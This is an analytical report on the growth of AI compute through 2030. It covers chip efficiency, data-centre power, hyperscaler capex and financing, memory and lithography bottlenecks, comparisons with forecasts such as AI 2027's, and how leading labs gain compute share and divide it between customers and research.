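Electricity demand grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more operations with the same energy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because operators adopted more efficient chips. At that rate, increasing compute 2.5 times in a year requires about 1.9 times as much power (own arithmetic).

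Compute has also grown faster than power at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Compute per watt at the record sites has therefore grown about 1.4 times a year (own arithmetic).

The next table uses Epoch AI's November figures for the five largest operating sites and its latest projections for Hyperion. The last column is this report's own calculation.

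| Site | Compute (H100e) | IT power | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 845 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 809 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,268 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 MW | 878 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | 827 |
| Meta Hyperion (early 2028) | 3,700,000 | 1,632 MW | 441 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. Hyperion needs about half as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, presumably because Epoch AI expects Meta to install a later generation of chips there.

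Energy efficiency, like performance per dollar, improves in steps, with large gains only when a new generation of chips arrives. The GB300s at Colossus 2 are from the same generation as the GB200s before them, and they draw slightly more power to do the same number of 8-bit operations.

### How much is going up for 2027

The boldest forecast, from SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), is that developers will add 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts under construction. Forty campuses account for more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027, and most of them are over halfway done, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. Customers have signed just under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases so far in 2026.

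SemiAnalysis sells this data and advertises it in the article, so it has a commercial interest in forecasting record growth. The investor Brad Gerstner of Altimeter called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed about 25, which he described as a hunch. Ontiveros and colleagues reply that the forty campuses alone nearly reach 25 gigawatts, which is a good answer if their construction data are right. They acknowledge shortages of labour and equipment but say their forecast already allows for delays.

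Other estimates fall between the two or below them. Dean's forecast implies an extra 33 gigawatts for AI in 2027. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. That range now looks too low, because the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, already have 20.4 gigawatts and don't include every AI data centre.

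Four of the five biggest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are due to reach full size in 2028. The largest of these is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. These sites can still add capacity in 2027, because developers switch them on building by building.

Growth of 2.5 times in new compute in 2027 depends on both a record year of construction and a quick move to Rubin and other new chips. That growth requires room for 82 million H100e. If chips installed in 2027 need as little power as Epoch AI projects for Hyperion, about 530 watts per H100e with cooling, this would take about 44 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's 50 gigawatts would be enough if nearly all of it goes to AI. Gerstner's 25 would hold about 47 million H100e, and new compute would grow only 1.4 times. If the new chips needed as much power as those at Colossus 2, even 50 gigawatts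 would hold only about 42 million (own arithmetic).

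## How long can the pace last?

New compute can probably keep growing by a factor of close to 2.5 a year through 2027, because much of what that requires is already on order or under construction. That pace looks hard to sustain afterwards, since shortages of money, electricity and chip factories could each slow growth between 2028 and 2030. Even then, on the estimates below, new compute would still grow by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 a year.

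### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Not all of that goes on AI, but other companies are investing in AI too. In May, Epoch AI expected the world's AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. That would be almost 1% of world output. Capex already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits.

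Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while the operating cash flow that pays for it has grown about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon for that quarter at minus $45.2 billion, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had free cash flow of $18.6 billion, so the four together were about $27 billion short (own arithmetic).

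A company can borrow or sell shares to cover such a gap. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. But if capex and cash flow start equal and keep growing at 70% and 23% a year, outside money has to cover 28% of spending after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three. For the four largest companies, starting from capex of about $730 billion in 2026, the third year's gap would be about $2.2 trillion (own arithmetic).

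Opinions differ on whether investors will pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information, in connection with a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, reports the view that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Both could be right, because Anthropic mostly rents its chips, so much of the bill falls first on suppliers such as Amazon and Google, whose cash flow has now turned negative.

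Spending plans for 2027 could keep compute growing at almost the recent pace. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion that year, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. In the New York Times, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs projection of about $750 billion for five of these companies in 2026. If both banks count the same companies, spending would grow 1.55 times. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, plans to raise its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, and including it brings the growth to 1.7 times. With performance per dollar improving 1.4 times a year, new compute would then grow about 2.4 times in 2027 (own arithmetic). This estimate depends on the top of Bank of America's range and on SpaceX tripling its budget.

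If lenders refused to lend more and capex could rise only as fast as operating cash flow, new compute would grow about 1.7 times a year (own arithmetic: 1.23 × 1.4). Two market forecasts imply slightly faster growth. The research firm IDC, cited by Satariano and colleagues, expects AI infrastructure investment to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion by 2029. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from infrastructure for training and inference to rise from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030 (own sum of its two categories). Both count spending more narrowly than Epoch AI does, so their growth rates are more useful than their totals. In both forecasts, spending grows a little over 30% a year, which implies that new compute would grow about 1.8 times a year (own arithmetic).

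### Electricity and permits

Data centres of all kinds used 64 gigawatts in 2025, roughly as much as Germany. Satariano and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis expects this to quadruple by the end of 2030. The compute forecast of Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts AI's share at 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If AI accounts for the whole increase in data-centre power, its supply would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. With chips becoming 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year, the compute stock could still double every year. This is our own estimate, and it loosely compares electricity used with capacity installed.

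Grid connections are slow, but developers can avoid the wait by generating power on site, as SpaceXAI did with gas turbines. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, also points to adapted aircraft engines and fuel cells, and does not consider power the final limit. Even so, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity it had arranged to use.

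Local opposition is harder to quantify. Satariano and colleagues describe protests in many communities over electricity prices, water and the environment. They expected data centres to be a major issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Ontiveros and colleagues argue that temporary bans on construction matter less than people think.

A ban in one county mostly moves the chips elsewhere. Europe 2031 assumes that chip makers already produce close to their maximum, wherever the chips go, and lists almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Opposition would lower the world total only if it spread faster than developers could find new sites. Even then, growth might slow only temporarily. If protests kept a fifth of each year's new capacity from opening, growth would fall from 2.5 times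 to 2 times in the first year, then return to 2.5 times from a lower level (own arithmetic). Opponents would have to block a growing share each year to slow growth for longer.

### Memory

Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and logic chips could replace data centres and power as the tightest constraint in 2027–28. AI chips already take most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so more supply has to come from new factories or from lines that now make ordinary memory. Switching those lines leaves less memory for other products, because high-bandwidth memory uses about four times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Wallstreetcn reports that Patel expects this to halve smartphone shipments.

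Rising memory prices are therefore likely to slow growth before a lack of memory stops anyone building. The bank Jefferies says the three main suppliers have unprecedented pricing power, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Wallstreetcn's report puts memory at 30% of the technology giants' capex in 2026. If memory prices then doubled, the same equipment would cost 30% more. With spending up 1.7 times and compute per dollar otherwise up 1.4 times, new compute would grow 1.8 times that year instead of 2.4 times (own arithmetic). Growth could recover the next year if prices stopped rising.

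### Wafers and lithography machines

The most advanced logic and memory chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a wafer. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The standard model costs about $200 million.

ASML has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines this year and plans 30% more for 2027 (ASML, 2026). It is considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. In April its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that six months later he acknowledged supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. ASML may be able to build perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, but the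 first phase of its new site will not open until 2029. Customers also wait more than a year for delivery after ordering, according to Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*.

AI's use of wafers could grow faster than the supply because it started from a small share. The four largest American chip designers used about 12% of advanced logic capacity for AI in 2025. If new compute grows 2.5 times a year and chips get 1.35 times as efficient each year, the area of silicon has to grow 1.85 times a year. In AI 2027's forecast, Dean assumed that factory capacity grows about 15% a year. At those rates, AI would need half of all advanced wafers in 2028, 80% in 2029 and more than the whole supply in 2030. If capacity grows 25% a year instead, AI's share reaches 85% in 2030 (own arithmetic).

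Phones, laptops and ordinary servers need the same wafers, so the squeeze would probably start before AI's share got that high, some time between 2028 and 2030. Once the share stops rising, AI chip production can grow only as fast as factory capacity. If capacity grows 15–30% a year and efficiency improves 1.35 times a year, new compute would grow about 1.6 to 1.8 times a year (own arithmetic).

### The forecasts

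The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has lowered its longer-run forecast. In 2025 it projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the project's newer figure for 2030, unpublished at the time, as 300 gigawatts, and extends it by a year to get 373 gigawatts for 2031.

| Forecast | What it measures | Path | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
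| Dean, for AI 2027 (2025) | AI chip production, by area | 1.65 times a year to 2027, then about 1.25 | Packaging and memory are the limit first, then wafers |
| AI Futures Project, newer figure | Power of the stock | 300 GW by 2030 | Supply bottlenecks slow the build-out |
| Europe 2031 | Power of the stock | About 30 GW in early 2026, 370 GW by 2031; yearly growth falls from 2.2 to 1.25 times | Lithography is the main brake |
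| Satariano and colleagues | H100e | About 200 million by the end of 2028 | The stock doubles every nine months |

Dean's forecast and Europe 2031's both include a growth factor of 1.25 a year, but compute grows faster than that in each. Dean's figure leaves out better chips. Multiplying it by his 1.35 for efficiency gives new compute that still grows about 1.7 times a year after 2027. Europe 2031's figure counts gigawatts, and the compute per gigawatt grows too. With that included, its forecast implies that the compute stock is growing about 2.9 times a year now and will be growing 1.7 times a year by 2031 (own arithmetic). The world would then still be adding around 75 gigawatts a year, 1.5 times what SemiAnalysis forecasts for all data centres in 2027.

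To check its total, Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031 and could in theory produce chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390–430 gigawatts, just above the forecast. This result depends on the 50% share, which is an assumption.

The press figure of 200 million chips by the end of 2028 is below the trend. It appears to start from 20 million chips in mid-2026, because tenfold growth takes 30 months if the stock doubles every nine months. But Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million was for the end of 2025, and by mid-2026 the stock was about 33 million. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the total at the end of 2028 will be about 340 million. A total of 200 million would mean the stock slightly less than doubled in each of 2027 and 2028 (own arithmetic).

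Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, concluded that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy would likely continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons that growth might depart from trend. Epoch AI was less confident in May 2026, when it said there was no guarantee that capex would keep growing rapidly after 2026.

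### What the full trend would take

The next table shows the spending and power needed if new compute grows 2.5 times a year to 2030. It starts from sales of 33 million H100e and AI capex of $1 trillion in 2026. It assumes that performance per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, so spending has to grow 1.79 times a year. It also assumes that new chips in 2026 need as much power as those at Colossus 2 and that energy efficiency then improves 1.34 times a year, so the power added each year has to grow 1.87 times. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

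| Year | New compute (million H100e) | AI capex | Added IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | $1.0 trillion | 28 GW |
| 2027 | 82 | $1.8 trillion | 52 GW |
| 2028 | 206 | $3.2 trillion | 97 GW |
| 2029 | 516 | $5.7 trillion | 181 GW |
| 2030 | 1,290 | $10.2 trillion | 338 GW |

The power figure for 2027 is higher than the earlier estimate of 44 gigawatts because it is based on the average rate of efficiency improvement, not on a jump to the chips planned for Hyperion.

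Spending in 2030 would be nearly 10% of today's world output. It would be $7.9 trillion if performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, and $13.7 trillion if it improved by a factor of 1.3. The starting figure of $1 trillion is also on the high side, because it is a rate that Epoch AI expected spending to approach during the year. If the total for 2026 is $700 billion, every later figure falls by 30%, but spending in 2030 would still be several trillion dollars.

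Electricity would also be hard to find. The 338 gigawatts added in 2030 would equal about a quarter of US generating capacity, which Dean puts at 1,280 gigawatts. The five-year total is about 700 gigawatts, which would require nearly all the chips that Europe 2031 estimates the world's EUV machines could make by 2031. Lithography limits would probably prevent this scenario even if the money and electricity were available.

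### If growth in sales stopped

The stock of AI compute would keep growing even if sales abruptly stopped growing. After a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth, the latest year's sales make up 60% of the stock. If sales then stay level, the stock grows from 1 to 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8 over the next three years, as the second column below shows. In the third column, spending stays level instead, while performance per dollar keeps improving 1.4-fold a year. These figures are our own arithmetic and don't subtract retired hardware.

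| Growth of the stock | Level sales | Level spending | Sales still growing 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.6 times | 1.84 times | 2.5 times |
| Second year | 1.38 times | 1.64 times | 2.5 times |
| Third year | 1.27 times | 1.55 times | 2.5 times |
| All three years | 2.8 times | 4.7 times | 15.6 times |

If sales reached 33 million H100e in 2026 and never rose again, the stock would still grow from about 53 million at the end of that year to about 152 million at the end of 2029, assuming no chips were retired. Retirements matter more when sales are flat than when they are growing fast. If every chip is scrapped after exactly four years, the stock grows by factors of 1.58, 1.33 and 1.18 in 2027, 2028 and 2029, then stops growing because each year's new chips only replace old ones (own arithmetic).

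A plateau in spending is more realistic than a plateau in compute, since chips would presumably keep improving. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online forum comment, forecasts a similar slowdown in the compute that leading companies use for training. Once each company has about 10 gigawatts, which it forecasts for around 2029–31, growth would slow to not much more than the rate at which hardware performance per dollar improves.

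### Which way could the forecasts be wrong?

Forecasters and suppliers have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Wall Street expected about $485 billion of AI capex for the year, and by July it expected about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect its 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. It now expects them to grow about 36%. In March 2026, Patel argued that lithography would be the limit after 2028, on the assumption that ASML would make fewer than 100 EUV machines a year. ASML now plans to make more than 100 in 2028. Patel also compares the bottlenecks to whack-a-mole, because solving one shortage exposes the next.

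These errors concern the next year or two, when high prices can draw extra output from existing factories. They are weaker evidence about 2029 or 2030, when further growth would need factories that nobody has built yet. There are precedents for long runs of fast growth, though most were slower. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives peak growth rates of 2x a year for mobile phone adoption (1980 to 1987), 1.5x a year for solar installation (2001 to 2010) and 3.3x a year for genome sequencing (2008 to 2015).

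Demand or financing could also fail before any physical limit matters. Satariano and colleagues point to the railway, electrification and dot-com booms, which all ended in downturns before the technology had paid off. Investors are already nervous. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after its October 2026 results, even though its cloud sales had more than doubled (The Business Times, *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026). That month, the cost of insuring American technology companies' debt against default hit a record, Khaleej Times reports.

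Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how finance could slow growth without a crash. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once. They prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold increase and look at the returns before deciding on the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so the wait between decisions gets longer, and growth slows even if investors approve every increase.

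So far, demand for AI chips has exceeded supply. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% during the year, which suggests that companies haven't overbuilt. Companies have also committed to much of the next round of spending. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion of future purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). These commitments make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, but they would also make a fall in demand more painful. The same article reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and to fall in 2029. If the larger companies kept their spending flat in 2029, new compute that year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4 times.

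## Why does compute at the leading AI companies grow faster than the world total?

The leading AI companies have outgrown the world total because they have been getting a larger share of it. A company's compute is the world's compute multiplied by the company's share, so the growth factors multiply too:

company growth = world growth × growth in share.

If the world's compute grows 2.5 times in a year and a company's share rises from 10% to 15%, the company ends the year with 3.75 times as much compute as it started with. The world total can keep growing for as long as factories keep making more and better chips, but the company's share has to stop rising at some point because it can't exceed 100%.

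### What the five largest developers have

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because it has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power to H100e by assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year match those Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. This gives about 0.1 million H100e at the end of 2023, 0.4 million at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and compute 17-fold. Better chips account for the difference, a factor of about 1.3 a year (own arithmetic).

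For the other developers, the estimates depend on leaked figures, company accounts and guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips. The next table combines the end-2025 medians and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the end-2024 medians from its documentation. The growth column and the totals are this report's own calculations.

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | Growth |
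|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0 times |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | 4.2 times |

The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in the same year, so the five companies' share rose from about 21% to 31% (own arithmetic). Their share of operating compute is higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and that the five probably had less than half. Using the newer median estimates above, the five had 38% of operating compute if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two (own arithmetic).

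The growth rates are less certain than the totals. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's reported cloud bills. This estimate is nearly the same for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e, but higher for the end of 2024, at 0.51 million. On these figures, OpenAI's compute would have grown 3.2 times in 2025, only slightly faster than the world total. In 2024 its share of the world's stock stayed at about 5% (own arithmetic).

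The estimate that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7 times compares a 2024 figure based on its cloud bill with a 2025 figure based mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill rose only 2.7 times, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, though its spending may have climbed steeply late in the year.

Spending in 2026 strengthens the case that the leading AI companies' share of world compute is rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, while capital expenditure at the large cloud companies is growing by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

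Converting that spending to chips is harder. If OpenAI's spending triples and a dollar rents 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, its compute grows 4.2 times. But rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and if OpenAI paid the higher price for everything it rents, tripling its spending would increase its compute only 2.3 times (own arithmetic). Long contracts protect it from most of that increase in price. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each company at 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly fourfold growth in H100-equivalents.

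### How a company gains share

OpenAI and Anthropic gain share by outbidding other customers for chips. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Investors have also lent against expected revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan.

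A company can increase its share of the world's compute by renting existing chips from another company. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic). The deal moved compute from SpaceXAI, a competitor, to Anthropic without changing the world total.

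At Google and Meta, the AI labs compete for chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses about 46% of Google's operating AI chips and that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses about 52% of Meta's. Most of the rest are used for cloud customers, advertising and social media recommendation systems. Giving the labs all the chips would multiply DeepMind's compute by about 2.2 and the Meta lab's by about 1.9 (own arithmetic), but each company could do this only once, and it would damage the businesses that pay for the chips.

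### When the share stops growing

If a company's compute grows by a factor c each year and the world's by a factor w, a starting share s₀ becomes

s(t) = s₀ × (c/w)^t

after t years. Epoch AI works through a deliberately simple example. Two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's compute triples. Their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

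If world compute grows by the newer rate of 2.5 times a year instead of 3, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic doubles in 1.5 years and passes 80% in three. The practical limit is probably well below 80%, because Google, Meta, Chinese companies and many others will keep chips for themselves. If the limit is half of the world's compute and the two companies had 20% at the end of 2025, they reach it after 3.2 years (early 2029) in Epoch AI's version and after 1.9 years (late 2027) with the slower world rate (own arithmetic).

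After that, the companies can grow only as fast as the world total. They could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the whole industry did the same, and Epoch AI calculates that this would require capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. With performance per dollar improving 1.4 times a year, capex would have to grow 2.9 times a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2029 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

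Shortages of money, electricity and chip factories could slow growth in the world total between 2028 and 2030. If a leading company also can't increase its share of the total by then, its compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, down from about 4. It could still train new models, so progress need not stop.

### How AI 2027's forecast compares

Dean used the same multiplication in April 2025, with OpenAI as his example of the leading company. He expected the world's compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The leading company's compute would then grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

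| | Dean's forecast, per year | 2025 (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| World's compute | 2.25 times | 2.9 times |
| OpenAI's share of the stock | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| OpenAI's compute | 3.4 times | 4.5 times |

OpenAI's compute grew faster than Dean expected but started from a lower level, so his forecasts of the total have been close so far. He forecast that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025 and 4 million during 2026. Assuming steady growth within each year, OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million in 2025 and will average about 3.8 million in 2026 if its compute quadruples again (own arithmetic).

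Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and uses 12 as an example. If compute per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, 12 gigawatts would be about 20 million H100e, which matches Dean's figure for the end of that year. But it would be about 15% of the world's compute instead of 20%, because the world total is ahead of his forecast (own arithmetic). OpenAI therefore has more room to gain share than Dean's scenario implies.

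### Why training compute has grown faster still

The training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, faster than even OpenAI's total compute has grown. More and better chips raised the performance of the leading AI supercomputers 2.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of 2 must have come from longer training runs and from using the available chips more fully (own arithmetic).

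Longer training runs are the first of these sources to run out. Dean estimated that OpenAI could have done a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 by using 100,000 H100s for four months. If a company doubled the length of its runs every year, a four-month run would become 16 months long after two years, and by then its competitors would be training on newer chips with better algorithms.

A simple model gives the best length. Suppose that the effective compute a company can devote to a new run grows continuously at a rate k, and that each run is stuck with the chips and algorithms it started with. For a run of length L that must end on a given date, total effective compute is proportional to

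L × e^(−kL),

which is largest when L = 1/k. If clusters grow 2.5 times a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, k is 2 × ln 2.5, or 1.83, and the best length is about six and a half months (own arithmetic). Developers can add chips and change methods during a run, so this is a loose limit, but it shows why runs can't keep getting longer.

The number of chips in a training run can grow for longer. If all 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 worked on one model for four months at 30% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grew 5-fold a year while the company's total grew 2.5-fold, a run of this length would need all of the company's chips in a little over four years (own arithmetic). No company would stop serving customers and running experiments for four months, so the real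 limit would come sooner. Better chips should contribute the longest, since they require only that chip makers keep releasing new generations.

It is unclear whether the fivefold trend has continued into 2026, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. Dean's forecast includes a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP finishing in February 2026, but too little data is public to tell whether any company did one. He also expected post-training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks after it has learned from a huge body of text, to rise from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026. Outsiders find it hard to estimate how much compute post-training uses. Growth in a company's total compute is better evidence for 2026, but it only shows how much compute the company could have used for training.

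### How a company divides its compute

A company has to divide its chips among customers, experiments, the final training runs of models it releases, and AI agents that help its staff. Published figures mostly separate only customer use from everything else. OpenAI's split for 2024 comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI study based on press reports. For 2025, OpenAI's figures come from Epoch AI, and Anthropic's come from Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*.

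| | Research and training | Running models for customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

OpenAI's spending on research compute grew 1.6-fold in 2025, while its spending on compute to serve customers grew about fourfold. If each year's spending split also applies to the chips OpenAI had that December, its research compute grew from about 0.28 million to 0.87 million H100e, or 3.2-fold, while its total compute grew 4.5-fold (own arithmetic). A forecast that assumes a company's research compute grows as fast as its total compute can therefore be too high.

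Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, not to the final training runs of the models it released. Dean instead put training runs at 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, the generation of artificial training data at 20% and experiments at only 4%. The estimates differ partly because Dean's table counts a large run for an unreleased model as training, while Epoch AI's study counts it as experimental compute. The difference still matters, because Dean's scenario has experiments growing to 35% of the leading company's compute by the end of 2027. If experiments already take about that share, the company can't multiply its experimental compute ninefold by moving chips from other uses.

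Internal agents' use of compute is growing fastest. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. The research organisation was using 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month.

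This is still a small part of OpenAI's compute. A thousand researchers each using $600 a day would use about $220 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. At $7,000 a day each, they would use 5%. Both percentages are presumably too high, because they value inference at customer prices rather than at what it costs OpenAI. But if use kept doubling every month, the 0.4% would become 28% in six months (own arithmetic). Either the doubling will slow soon or agents will start using chips that would otherwise go to experiments and customers.

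### Customers against research

Customer demand seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which grows about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all the world's Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI compute, had run the open model Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, they could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, as in long agentic tasks, they could have produced only 500 million.

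Demand at current prices could be from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. The growth figure is based on the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers. At these rates, demand would take about a year and a half to exceed capacity for short requests, even on the highest estimate. For long requests, demand may already exceed capacity (own arithmetic).

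Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. A token from a small model that summarises search results needs far less compute than one from the best coding model, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of tokens each kind of model produces. If much of the growth in tokens comes from small models, demand for compute is growing less than tenfold. Smaller models are also improving quickly, so the same chips can serve more requests at a given quality.

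However, there were clear signs of a compute shortage in the spring of 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits and had frequent outages, and that some business customers had left for competitors. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record capital spending.

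If customers use half of a company's compute and its total quadruples, research compute triples when customer use grows fivefold, doubles when it grows sixfold and stays the same when it grows sevenfold. At eightfold growth, customers would use all of the company's compute (own arithmetic). Such a company couldn't meet a tenfold increase in demand, so it would have to raise prices, limit usage or offer smaller models. Serving customers also brings in the revenue that pays for the next round of chips, so a company that cut their compute to speed up its research would have trouble growing later.

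Dean expected the leading company to prioritize its own research over serving customers. In his scenario, it delays releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful for that research, and the share of its compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. At OpenAI, customers' share of compute spending instead rose in 2025, from about 29% to about half.

A company could reverse this quickly, since the same chips can often do both jobs. If it cut the share of its compute that serves customers from half to 13%, the compute left for everything else would grow to 1.7 times its size without any new chips (own arithmetic). It could not do the same with chips that a cloud partner controls. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on compute that Epoch AI estimates is up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI may be unable to move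 those chips to research.

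## How does compute growth affect when AI research is automated?

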